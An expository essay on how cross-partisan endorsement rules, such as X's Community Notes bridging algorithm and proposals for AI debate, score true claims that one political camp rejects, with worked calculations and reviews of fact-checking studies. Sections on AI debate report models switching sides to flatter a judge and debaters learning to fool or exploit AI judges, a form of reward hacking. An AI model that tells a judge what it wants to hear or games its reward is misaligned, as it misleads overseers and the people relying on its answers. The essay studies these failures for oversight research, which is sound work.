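# Rewarding Arguments That Persuade Both Political Camps When the Evidence Favors One

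## Debate, rival judges and one-sided evidence: the background

A cross-partisan endorsement rule scores a statement or argument highly only if members of rival political groups both endorse it. The social network X uses one to decide which user-written corrections appear under posts, and researchers have proposed training AI systems on the same signal. The rule is appealing mainly because a text that both sides accept is less likely to be propaganda for either. The difficulty arises when the evidence clearly supports an answer that one side doesn't want.

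The evidence about Barack Obama's birthplace clearly favors one side. The state of Hawaii holds the record of his birth in Honolulu on August 4, 1961, two Honolulu newspapers printed the announcement that month, and the White House published the full certificate in April 2011. Democrats overwhelmingly accept that he was born there, but for years after the certificate was published, polls found that a large share of Republicans doubted it. Suppose two people argue the question before a mixed audience, one citing the records and the other claiming that officials forged them. The first person is right, and persuades nearly all the Democrats but only a minority of the Republicans. A rule that requires endorsement from both groups would give that argument a poor score. The rule may have failed here, or its score may reflect something other than truth, such as which statements both groups trust.

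### AI debate

The same difficulty arises in a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests setting two AI systems against each other in front of a judge. Both systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one system's win is the other's loss. Training consists of many such games, in which the AI plays against a copy of itself and shifts toward whatever wins. The judge's verdict is therefore the training target, the score that training pushes an AI system to raise. The judge is told to reward true and useful statements, but truth affects training only through the judge's verdict.

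A judge who knows less than the debaters can still get the right answer, because each debater has every reason to find the flaw in the other's case. Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought about passports at the start, but now has one small point to check.

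Their more formal example is a count of the prime numbers up to some enormous limit, which no judge could verify directly. A debater who gives a false total must also give a false count for the lower or upper half of the range. The opponent points out the false half, the debater has to defend it by splitting it again, and this continues until they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect play on both sides, an idealized judge capable only of quick checks can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes working out perfect play in any competitive game of limited length.

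In both examples, the outcome depends on the judge getting the last step right. The proposal also depends on honest debaters having an advantage along the way. Irving and colleagues claimed that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," and treated this as something to test. In their own small experiment, the judge was a program that tried to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them, with the liar committed to one false digit in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9%. That is a large gain, but unlike a human judge, the program could not prefer one answer to another. Irving and colleagues conceded that someone could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs in photographs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. A research agenda from later the same year, *Scalable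 agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), left open whether lying is harder than refuting a lie when statements are not easy to fact-check.

### Judges who already have a side

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. Psychologists call this tendency to rate an argument by whether we like its conclusion, rather than by whether the conclusion follows, belief bias. Debate is vulnerable to it because the exchange follows a single line of argument, so a refutation can rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. In the Obama case, that premise is that Hawaii's health department keeps honest records. However skillfully the debaters narrow the dispute, it will still come down to whether the certificate is genuine, which the judge may decide based on party.

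The first remedy that Irving and colleagues suggested was a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. This helps when judges make scattered mistakes, since the mistakes tend to cancel, but it does little when judges lean the same way. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, an essay on the theory of debate, argues that enough sampling can overcome random error in human answers, while systematic error needs a separate solution. Political identity produces systematic error. Suppose that 70% of the available judges belong to one party and that all of them vote with it. Adding judges then makes the result worse, because a single random judge sides with that party 70% of the time, a majority of three does so 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%.

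An AI trained on such verdicts has a reason to work out what the judge wants to hear and argue for that. Some current models already tend to do this without any training in debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recorded which side each of four AI models consistently favored on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The researchers then described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with that view, and let the model choose which side to argue. In one case, a model that ranked duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. The models frequently switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

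Expecting an opponent did not reliably stop the models from switching positions to suit the judge. Carro and colleagues gave them the same choice in consultancy, a comparison condition in which a single AI argues alone. Two of the models switched more often in consultancy, as they would if expecting an opponent keeps a debater honest, but the other two switched more often when they expected an opponent. The experiment shows that the models will pick their position to suit the judge, but it could not show whether flattery beats truth, because the questions had no agreed right answers.

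Replacing the human judge with an AI model does not obviously help either. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), AI models read both sides of real debates from the website Debate.org. Their preferences varied more with the debaters' political orientation than the original human audience's votes had.

Requiring approval from both sides is meant to prevent a debater from winning by telling one side what it wants to hear. Suppose a flattering argument persuades 90% of conservative judges and 20% of liberal judges, while a plainer argument persuades half of each. If the judges are evenly split and the score is the share who approve, the flattering argument wins, 55% to 50%. If the score is instead the lower of the two groups' approval rates, the flattering argument loses, 20% to 50%.

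But an argument from the birth records could also win approval from 90% of one side and 20% of the other. The rule's only input is the approval rates, so it would score the honest argument and the flattering one the same.

### Camps, and answers they welcome

A *camp* is a group of people who share a political identity and tend to judge contested claims alike. An answer is *congenial* to a camp if it fits what the camp already believes or wants to be true. Evidence is *one-sided* when the best-supported answer to a question is congenial to only one camp.

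Evidence is one-sided when it favors one political camp's position over the other's, which is a separate matter from how strong it is. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops on the market carried more risk to human health than conventional ones. Many Americans doubt that these foods are safe, but surveys find the doubters in both parties in roughly similar numbers, not mainly on the left as is often assumed. The question is therefore a poor example of one-sided evidence, however strong the science is.

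Nuclear power is a better example. Even counting deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, it has killed hundreds of times fewer people per unit of electricity than coal has, mainly because air pollution from coal kills so many. American polls have long found more support for nuclear plants among Republicans than among Democrats, though Democratic support has grown in recent years. The match is imperfect because people also object to the plants' cost and waste, so opposing them doesn't necessarily mean believing they are deadly. Still, the well-supported answer on safety suits the right better, while the well-supported answers on the birthplace question and on whether human activity is warming the climate suit the left better.

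Individual claims can also challenge the camp that is usually closer to the science. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct experiment on one-sided evidence. The researchers screened 650 people and recruited 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The AIs debated claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, which a firm believer in masks may find hard to judge on its merits. The two groups only loosely represent political camps, because the researchers sorted people by their beliefs about the pandemic, not by party.

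All of these are purely factual questions. Some record, measurement or count would settle them for anyone who accepted it. A moral question has no such record. Whether the law should protect hate speech is one: two people could agree on every effect that a ban would have and still disagree about how much weight to give the freedom to offend. (Whether American courts currently protect such speech is a factual question, and they mostly do.)

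Studies can measure whether school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schooling, improve test scores, but how far parents' choice should outweigh the claims of a common public school system is a question of values. When a judge rejects an argument for vouchers, the vote alone does not show whether the judge rejected its factual claims or its values, and a camp can dispute the studies when it really objects to the values.

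Both sides can approve of the same answer on questions of all these kinds, provided that people are rating an answer and not choosing a winner. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated AI responses on 20 political issues. Every issue had at least one response with an approval score above 0.60 from both sides, and the best responses on hate speech and on vouchers reached 0.70 from both. Participants still disagreed with each other about hate speech while approving of the same response, and on a moral question that may be all one can ask of a response. On a factual question, approval from both sides doesn't show that the response is correct.

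### How far the rule has been tried

Crowd fact-checking applies the rule at scale. On X's Community Notes, launched in 2021, users propose short notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate them. A bridging algorithm publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. According to Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Meta had by then adopted a similar system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, YouTube was testing one, and TikTok was introducing its own, called Footnotes.

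AI systems already write notes that are judged by this test. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field trial on X in which 13.07% of AI-written notes earned helpful status, compared with 18.02% of human-written ones. Raters marked fewer of the AI's notes as unhelpful, 1.12% compared with 4.13%. The comparison is rough because the AI writers submitted later and so collected fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings.

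Training an AI on the rule is so far mostly a proposal. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, call it reinforcement learning from community feedback. A model would first learn to predict how different types of users would rate a note. The system would combine those predictions into an expected helpfulness score, meaning the part of a note's ratings that the raters' viewpoints cannot explain. The AI writer would then train to raise that score. Li and colleagues warn that if helpfulness scores diverge from accuracy, the writer may learn to produce polished notes that are wrong, or may settle into a bland style that they call "optimally inoffensive".

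Two recent papers superficially resemble this proposal. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name, reinforcement learning from community feedback, for training on which scientific papers attract more citations, and it does not involve political camps. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) does concern politics. On half of its training prompts, an AI judge scores the response for bias on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward is highest at the balanced midpoint, whether or not people on either side would endorse the response.

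Researchers have trained AI debaters, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have trained them on cross-partisan endorsement. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debaters argued about stories that the judge could not fully see, and the measure of success was whether the judge reached the right answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that an AI trained against a single AI judge learns to fool it, and that adding an opponent reduces this. The full paper of the same title (2026) cautions that results may differ on tasks involving value judgments. It also describes debaters exploiting the judge as the default outcome of debate training unless the designers restrict them, for instance with word limits.

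The closest approach so far uses panels of judges but does not train the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) formed panels of judges with opposing initial beliefs and had them discuss or vote after reading a debate. In one version, a panel of AI judges had to reach consensus, which is close to requiring endorsement from both camps. However, the beliefs concerned matters such as whether supersonic airliners had ever existed, not politics.

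## How the rule scores a true claim that one camp rejects

Suppose 90% of camp A but only 20% of camp B endorse a true claim similar to the one about Obama's birthplace. Whether a cross-partisan endorsement rule accepts the claim depends on the formula its designers use to measure endorsement by both camps. There are at least three such formulas, and they treat the claim differently.

### A majority in each camp

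The simplest rule accepts a claim only if more than 50% of each camp endorses it. A true claim endorsed by 90% of camp A and 20% of camp B therefore fails. If every judge has to take a side, 10% of camp A and 80% of camp B endorse the claim's denial, which also fails, so there is no verdict.

The rule gives no verdict whenever the majorities of the two camps disagree. A true claim accepted by 99% of camp A and 49% of camp B still gets no verdict. This means a falsehood can pass only if most people in both camps believe it, but a true claim that one camp rejects can't pass until most of that camp accepts it. A platform can show nothing when there is no verdict, but a training process needs a number for every debate, so its designers have to decide what score to give in these cases.

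### Two answers, compared by their lower score

Designers can have the rule always pick a winner instead of sometimes giving no verdict. Each judge chooses one of two opposed answers, as the judge in an AI debate does. Each answer's score is its share of the votes in the camp that likes it less, and the answer with the higher score wins.

Online platforms for public deliberation already score statements in roughly this way. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues describe two of them in *The Structure of Bridging*. Remesh scores a statement by its lowest approval rate across groups that the organizers usually fix in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. Polis groups participants by how they vote and multiplies the groups' approval rates.

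In the invented case, 90% of camp A and 20% of camp B pick the true answer, so it scores 0.2, the lower of the two shares. The false answer gets 10% and 80%, so it scores 0.1, and the true answer wins. If only 70% of camp A pick the true answer and camp B stays at 20%, the true answer still scores 0.2. The false answer then gets 30% and 80%, so it scores 0.3 and wins.

Let *a* and *b* be the shares of camps A and B that pick the true answer. Everyone else picks the false one, so its shares are 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*. If *a* is larger than *b*, the true answer's lower score is *b*, and the false answer's is 1 − *a*, because a smaller share of camp A picks it. The true answer wins when *b* > 1 − *a*, which is the same as *a* + *b* > 1. The condition is the same if *b* is larger.

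Dividing both sides by two gives (*a* + *b*)/2 > 1/2, so the truth wins exactly when its average share across the two camps is more than half. The rule therefore picks the same winner as a majority vote in which each camp has equal weight. The margins are also the same. With shares of 90% and 20%, the truth leads by 0.2 to 0.1 on lower scores and by 0.55 to 0.45 on averages, a margin of 0.10 both times. Multiplying the two shares, as Polis does, gives 0.18 to 0.08, also a margin of 0.10. In all three cases the margin is *a* + *b* − 1.

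Under this condition, the more united camp wins. In the first case, 90% of camp A support the true claim and 80% of camp B support the false one, so camp A wins. If camp A's support drops to 70%, camp B wins. The evidence affects the outcome only by changing how united each camp is.

Equal weighting can still protect the true answer when one camp has more judges. If 70% of the judges came from camp B, a head count would give the true answer 41% of the votes (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), and it would lose. But designers could get the same protection by seating equal numbers from each camp and counting votes, without invoking endorsement by both sides.

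In the earlier example, a flattering argument won on the average but lost to a plainer one on lower scores. The two methods could disagree because those judges rated each argument separately, so one argument could gain approval without the other losing any. When judges must pick one of two answers, each vote for one answer takes a vote from the other, which makes the lower score and the average equivalent. The methods can disagree again if judges may reject both answers. They can also disagree with three camps, because the lower-score test then depends only on the camps with the highest and lowest shares.

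The equivalence also covers only who wins and by how much. The incentives would change if designers rewarded each debater with the lower of its scores from the two camps, regardless of the opponent's scores. The honest debater could then gain only by persuading more of camp B, and the dishonest one only by persuading more of camp A. Neither would have much reason to address the people already on its side, which some designers might consider an improvement.

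### The bridging algorithm

Community Notes does not ask its raters which party they support, so its algorithm has to work out from the ratings alone who usually disagrees with whom. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which takes its title from the system's original name, set out the formula. A rating counts as 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not, and X later added "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5. The algorithm predicts each rating as a sum:

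predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean reflects how readily raters call notes helpful, and the rater intercept reflects how lenient this rater is. The two factors place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept captures the part of the ratings that the other terms don't explain, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm estimates all these values together to best fit the actual ratings. It has no information about which end of the line is left or right, and the signs are arbitrary (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*).

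Now put the invented claim into a note, and treat endorsing it as rating it helpful. Suppose the global mean is 0.30, every rater's intercept is zero, and the rater factor is +1 for everyone in camp A and −1 for everyone in camp B. The average rating is 0.9 in camp A and 0.2 in camp B, so two equations must hold:

0.30 + note intercept + note factor = 0.9

0.30 + note intercept − note factor = 0.2

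Adding them gives a note intercept of 0.25, and subtracting them gives a note factor of 0.35.

Suppose someone also writes a vaguer note for the same post that doesn't address the contested claim. In the birthplace dispute, it might say only that the White House released a document in 2011. If 75% of each camp find it helpful, its intercept is 0.45 and its factor is 0. Wojcik and colleagues publish a note when its intercept reaches 0.40, so the vaguer note appears under the post instead of the one that states the true claim.

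In this simplified setting, the intercept is the average of the two camps' shares minus the global mean, which gives 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25 for the true note and 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45 for the vaguer one. The bridging algorithm therefore depends on the same average as the contest between two answers, but requires it to be higher. With a global mean of 0.30, the two shares must add up to at least 1.4, compared with a little more than 1 in the contest. Even if everyone in camp A endorsed the true note, it would still need 40% of camp B. But a note endorsed by all of camp A and 45% of camp B would score 0.425 and appear, although most of camp B rejected it.

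The factors matter when one camp supplies most of the ratings. Suppose 190 people from camp A and 10 from camp B rate the true note, and each camp finds it helpful in the same proportion as before. Then 173 of the 200 call it helpful, or 86.5%. An earlier version of Birdwatch recommended any note that at least 84% of its raters found helpful, so it would have recommended this one. The bridging algorithm still scores it at about 0.25 because it accounts for who is rating. This stops a large camp from publishing whatever it likes, but here it also stops a true note.

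### What the penalties change

Many notes have only a handful of ratings, so many combinations of values would fit about equally well. To handle this, the algorithm penalizes large values, a standard technique called regularization. It minimizes the squared prediction errors plus 0.15 times the squared intercepts and 0.03 times the squared factors. Wojcik and colleagues made the intercept penalty five times heavier because they cared more about keeping bad notes out than about letting every good one in, and because they wanted the factors to explain as much as possible before any credit went to the note itself. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) used the same two values when they refit the model on 212.9 million public ratings in *Two Fault Lines*, and they describe them as matching X's open-source code.

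When both camps have rated a note in equal numbers, the penalties change its intercept very little. If the other values stay fixed, the intercept is the sum of the note's adjusted ratings divided by n + 0.15, where n is the number of ratings and an adjusted rating is the rating minus the global mean, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term. With 20 ratings from each camp, the penalties lower the true note's intercept from 0.25 to 0.249 and the vaguer note's from 0.45 to 0.448, so neither crosses the threshold.

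The penalties matter much more when only one camp, say camp A, has rated the true note. The intercept and the factor must together add about 0.6 to the global mean to match an average rating of 0.9, and any split of that 0.6 fits the ratings equally well. Equal penalties would divide it into 0.3 each. Because the intercept's penalty is five times heavier, the split with the smallest total penalty puts about 0.1 in the intercept and 0.5 in the factor. The algorithm attributes most of camp A's support to viewpoint.

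The true note's score then rises when camp B arrives, even though four out of five of the newcomers reject it. It rises because camp B's average rating is 0.2, above the −0.1 that the earlier values predicted. The score climbs from 0.1 and levels off near 0.25. More ratings in the same proportions make the estimate more certain but don't bring the score closer to 0.40.

The published thresholds match this account with small variations. The default publication threshold in one file of X's scoring code, *sourcecode/scoring/mf_group_scorer.py*, is also 0.40. The cutoff for marking a note unhelpful was −0.08 in 2022. It now starts at −0.05 and drops further for notes with large factors, which puts it at −0.33 for the true note. The true note's score of 0.25 is between the two cutoffs, so its status is "needs more ratings", which is misleading because more ratings won't help. X also requires a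 note's factor to be smaller than 0.5 in size, and the true note meets that condition at 0.35.

X's full system also includes separate models for topics and groups of users, but this formula seems to account for much of the outcome. Andreou and Sirivianos compared random pairs of notes in a one-axis refit. When they paired a published note with a rejected one, the published note had the higher intercept 99.3% of the time. This fell to 88.0% when they paired published notes with any unpublished note, including those that, like the invented note, were neither published nor rejected.

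Even favorable filtering of raters would not rescue the note. After a first run, Wojcik and colleagues dropped raters who had matched the provisional labels less than 66% of the time, along with some whose own notes had done badly, and then ran the model again. These filters removed roughly half of all raters. Suppose they removed half of camp B and, by luck, kept everyone in it who had endorsed the true note. Endorsement in camp B would double to 40%. With the global mean unchanged, the note would score 0.35, which is still too low.

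### A partisan claim with the same ratings

The claim's truth played no part in any of these calculations. If it were instead a rumor that flatters camp A, with the same 90% and 20%, every result would stay the same:

| Claim | Camp A | Camp B | Majority in each camp | Against its opposite, by lower score | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, unwelcome to camp B | 90% | 20% | no verdict | wins, 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.25, not published |
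| False, flattering to camp A | 90% | 20% | no verdict | wins, 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.25, not published |
| True, with weaker support in camp A | 70% | 20% | no verdict | loses, 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.15, not published |
| Vaguer note | 75% | 75% | passes | wins, 0.75 to 0.25 | 0.45, published |
| True, with grudging support in camp B | 100% | 45% | no verdict | wins, 0.45 to 0 | 0.425, published |

A more sophisticated formula would not separate the first two rows. Blair and colleagues define a family of bridging scores that depend only on the groups' approval rates and relative sizes, so any score in the family gives the same result for two statements with the same approval rates. They propose dividing participants in many ways instead of relying on one fixed division. For each of the other statements, they separate the participants who approve of it from those who don't, then average the results. This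 can reveal divisions that a single left-right split would miss. But the input is still a table of votes, so two statements with the same supporters still get the same score.

Goyal and colleagues' proposal to give more weight to raters with a good record looks more promising. Their model estimates how closely each rater's past ratings follow note quality once the viewpoint term is removed. In tests on 45 million ratings from the months before the 2024 US election, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy. However, shifting weight between the camps would not help the invented note, because the viewpoint term already accounts for their entire disagreement. The adjusted ratings average 0.9 − 0.30 − 0.35 = 0.25 in camp A and 0.2 − 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.25 in camp B.

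The note's score would rise if the 20% of camp B who endorsed it had better records than the 80% who didn't. That is plausible for a true claim, since careful people may be more willing to accept unwelcome facts. But a "good record" here means agreement with quality estimates that the model learned from everyone's ratings. Goyal and colleagues state that there is no ground truth for note quality, and that anyone who tried to assign truth labels would draw criticism from one camp or both. The accuracy they report on real notes therefore measures internal consistency. A false claim that appealed to the same members of camp B would also score higher.

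The ratings alone are equally consistent with camp B denying a fact and with camp B correctly rejecting a rumor. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as a birth record or an expert's check of a sample of notes. That information could show that camp B's rejections are unreliable on a certain subject, which would be a reason to discount them on that subject.

The contest between two answers makes the more harmful error, though, because it names the false answer as the winner, while the bridging algorithm leaves the true note unpublished and readers see the post without a correction. A higher threshold makes endorsing a falsehood less likely. At a global mean of 0.30, the bridging algorithm would publish a denial of the truth only if *a* + *b* fell to 0.6 or below, whereas the contest picks the denial as soon as the sum drops below 1.

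This protection comes from the threshold, not the score. If 70% of camp A and 20% of camp B support the true claim, the true note scores 0.15. A note asserting the opposite, with 30% and 80% support, scores 0.25. Both fall below the threshold, so neither appears on the platform. But the training that Li and colleagues propose uses the expected score as the reward, with no threshold. An AI trained this way would get a higher reward for the false note than for the true one, and the highest for the vaguer note, which scores 0.45.

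## The view that agreement across camps tracks accuracy

The 90% and 20% in those calculations are invented, so the calculations show only how the formulas treat a given pattern of approval. Whether accurate notes tend to win approval from both camps, and inaccurate ones don't, depends on how real people judge them. Some defenders of cross-partisan endorsement think people judge well enough for agreement between the camps to be a good sign of truth.

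The argument for this view starts with motivated skepticism, political psychologists' term for people's tendency to check a claim harder when they dislike it. A Republican who reads a note correcting a Republican senator has a reason to open the link, see whether the quotation is complete and compare the dates, while a Democrat may accept the same note without checking it. If many Republicans still call the note helpful, it has held up under scrutiny from the readers most eager to find fault with it.

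Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, make a related case for replies to misinformation. Take a false claim that group A tends to believe and group B doesn't. A reply that only A approves probably repeats the falsehood, and a reply that only B approves will change few minds in A. If both approve a reply, B's approval suggests that it corrects the claim, and A's approval suggests that believers find it convincing. This explains persuasion well, but it leaves a gap in explaining accuracy because it assumes that the original claim is false. If the claim is true, B's members can approve a reply that attacks it without giving up anything they believe, so the only safeguard is whether A's members can recognize a bad correction.

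Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all proposed notes are accurate. The camp that welcomes a note approves it 95% of the time if it is accurate and 70% of the time if it isn't. The other camp approves 40% of the accurate notes and 5% of the inaccurate ones. The welcoming camp's approval alone raises the chance that a note is accurate from 50% to only 58%. Approval from both camps raises it to 92%, because 38% of accurate notes pass (0.95 × 0.40) but only 3.5% of inaccurate ones do (0.70 × 0.05).

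In this example the unwelcoming camp rejects most accurate notes, but its approval is still strong evidence of accuracy because it approves accurate notes eight times as often as inaccurate ones. If it approved 30% of the inaccurate notes instead of 5%, the 92% would fall to 64%. Multiplying the rates also assumes that the two camps make their mistakes independently. Both camps would readily approve a falsehood they both like, such as a flattering legend about the country's founders.

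### Whether partisans find real errors

The argument therefore depends on people being able to tell true from false even in material they dislike. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 2,380 Americans in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*. Each participant saw 80 headlines: 30 true news stories, 30 false ones from the fact-checking site Snopes, and 20 entertainment items. Half of the news favored Democrats and half favored Republicans. Participants flagged headlines they thought were false or misleading and had to explain each flag in writing.

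Whether a headline was true affected flagging much more than which party it favored. Compared with the odds of flagging a false headline that favored the other side, the odds were 79% as high for a false headline that favored the participant's own side and 21% as high for a true headline that favored the other side. The researchers also scored participants on political motivation, combining hostility to the other party, extremity on the issues and political knowledge. The more motivated half wrote 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines, while the less motivated half wrote 5,305, of which 61.5% were. Random flagging would have put 37.5% of flags on false headlines. The pattern was similar when the researchers analyzed hostility and extremity separately, which suggests that knowledge alone does not explain it.

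Martel and colleagues then looked at Twitter notes from the program's first five months, January to June 2021, when it was a small pilot. They hired two fact-checkers to assess 461 of the tweets that contributors had called misleading. The fact-checkers agreed with 79.4% of the notes on those tweets. Contributors clearly chose targets by party, since about 83% of the notes whose authors' politics the researchers could infer were on tweets that favored the other side. But the fact-checkers also considered the tweet misleading for roughly four in five of those notes, compared with about 71% of the notes in which contributors criticized their own side.

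This is good evidence that hostile readers find real errors, but weaker evidence about how they respond to a correction aimed at their own side. Someone who flags posts can choose the easy cases, whereas a Republican rating a note on a Republican's post has to judge that particular note. Earlier research cited by Martel and colleagues found that contributors rated notes by members of their own party more favorably. A later version of their paper, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, reports that politically motivated users also supply high-quality ratings, without harming the system's overall results.

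### Balanced crowds and professional fact-checkers

Earlier experiments asked people to rate material they had not chosen. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected as candidates for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 laypeople each rated 20 articles after reading only the headlines and opening sentences. The researchers averaged the ratings of small crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

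The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement. A balanced crowd of eight laypeople who could see the publisher's name reached a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66. Given one article that most of the fact-checkers called true and one that they didn't, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time. On articles where all three fact-checkers agreed, this rose to at least 90%.

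Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, yet an all-Democratic crowd did not do significantly better than a politically balanced one. Allen and colleagues expected any partisan distortion in a balanced crowd to cancel out. If Democrats rate a story two points too high and Republicans two points too low, the average is right. But if only the Republicans are off by two points, the average is off by one.

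In Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox*, researchers describe a similar test with weaker results. Their best crowds scored 68%, against a benchmark of 69.4% for professionals on the same articles. Those crowds needed machine learning to combine their ratings, and the researchers concluded that no approach matched a single professional.

Allen and colleagues averaged the ratings without requiring both camps to agree. Their method is similar to the bridging algorithm's in the simplified setting described earlier, where the helpfulness score is the average of the two camps' approval minus a constant. So the experiment gives some reason to think that such a score would usually rank true material above false. But the researchers paid their raters and assigned the articles at random, and they warned that the results might not carry over to Twitter's program, where users choose what to rate.

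### The notes that the bridging algorithm selects

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm's choices on Twitter users who were not contributors. Some respondents saw a tweet alone. Others saw the tweet with a note and said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group saw both and said whether the note was helpful.

In December 2021, people who saw notes picked by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, compared with 22% for notes that passed the older 84% test. The researchers used these results to choose their algorithm, so the 41% figure may overstate its effect. In April 2022 they tested the chosen version on 46 newer notes, using a slightly lower bar than the one for publication, and the reduction was about 26%. The effects on Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly. In a separate experiment on the live platform, people who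 saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

Compared with the other selection methods, the new algorithm raised the share of people who found the notes helpful by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats. Even so, nearly 80% of Democrats called the selected notes at least somewhat helpful in April 2022, compared with close to half of Republicans, so the algorithm can select notes that many Republicans don't find helpful.

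These results concern persuasion. Nobody in the survey checked whether the notes were correct, and a convincing false note would also have made people doubt the tweet. The researchers, who all worked at Twitter, say the process does not guarantee that notes meet a minimum standard of accuracy. The notes also made no significant difference when the survey asked whether the tweet was "accurate" instead of whether respondents agreed with its specific claim. The researchers suspected that people who accept a factual correction may still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

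Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024), a medical team not involved in the balanced-crowd experiment, tested accuracy directly in *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, published in *JAMA*. Medical professionals rated a sample of 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them accurate. Vaccines are a hard test for the rule because American views of them divided sharply by party. The result also fits evidence on how people rate notes. According to *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025), raters were much more likely to find a note helpful if it linked to an outside source, and they marked down notes whose sources were strongly biased to the left or right.

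### More published notes on Republicans' posts

The record on X counts against a complaint critics sometimes make about cross-partisan rules, that they correct both sides equally whatever the facts are. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. They estimated each poster's party in three ways, two based on follower networks and one on an AI model's analysis of the person's recent posts. They kept only people for whom at least two methods agreed.

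The bridging algorithm rated 19,569 of those notes helpful. Republicans had written 69.79% of the posts that these notes corrected, and Democrats 30.21%. Republicans' share was largest on health, at 81.9%, and smallest on the economy, at 63.7%.

The algorithm has no quota for either party and shows every note that wins over enough raters from both camps. Of all the notes that users proposed, 60.05% were on Republicans' posts, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Notes on Republicans' posts also passed more often, 10.41% of the time compared with 6.78% for notes on Democrats' posts. As a result, the ratio among notes that appeared was wider, at about 2.3 to 1.

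Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans share more misinformation than Democrats and that political bias cannot explain the gap. Professional fact-checking has found a gap in the same direction. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) cites research in which PolitiFact rated Republican statements false about three times as often as Democratic ones. Many Republicans attribute that gap to liberal fact-checkers. That explanation is harder to apply to notes that needed approval from raters who usually disagree.

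The size of the ratio is less secure. Renault and colleagues got 1.7 and 2.1 when they used each of their two follower-based methods alone. More importantly, people choose which posts to annotate, so the 60–40 split among proposed notes arises before the algorithm is applied. *Request a Note* (2025) found that even among posts on which users had asked for a note, contributors were more likely to write one if the author was a Republican. They also favored posts that an AI model judged more misleading, so their choices may partly reflect real differences in accuracy. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found that in the program's early days most notes were on posts by people who appeared to lean liberal. The split has since reversed, so either the misinformation changed or the contributors and their targets did.

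Differences in audience size could matter too. Renault and colleagues compared their results with a random sample of 474,394 posts and found that Democrats posted more than Republicans, so posting volume alone doesn't explain the gap. But post counts don't measure how many people saw the posts, and Wojcik and colleagues found early on that views were the main predictor of whether a tweet got a note. If Republicans' posts reached more people in 2023 and 2024, they would have attracted more notes even at the same error rate.

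The higher pass rate for notes on Republicans' posts is also ambiguous. Those notes may have been right more often, or Republican raters may have been more willing to accept corrections of their own side. Suppose each party's posts attract 1,000 accurate notes. If enough Republicans approve 120 of the notes on their side's posts, and enough Democrats approve only 60 on theirs, Republicans' posts will have twice as many published notes even though Republicans made no more errors. A camp can therefore protect its own posts by refusing to approve corrections of them.

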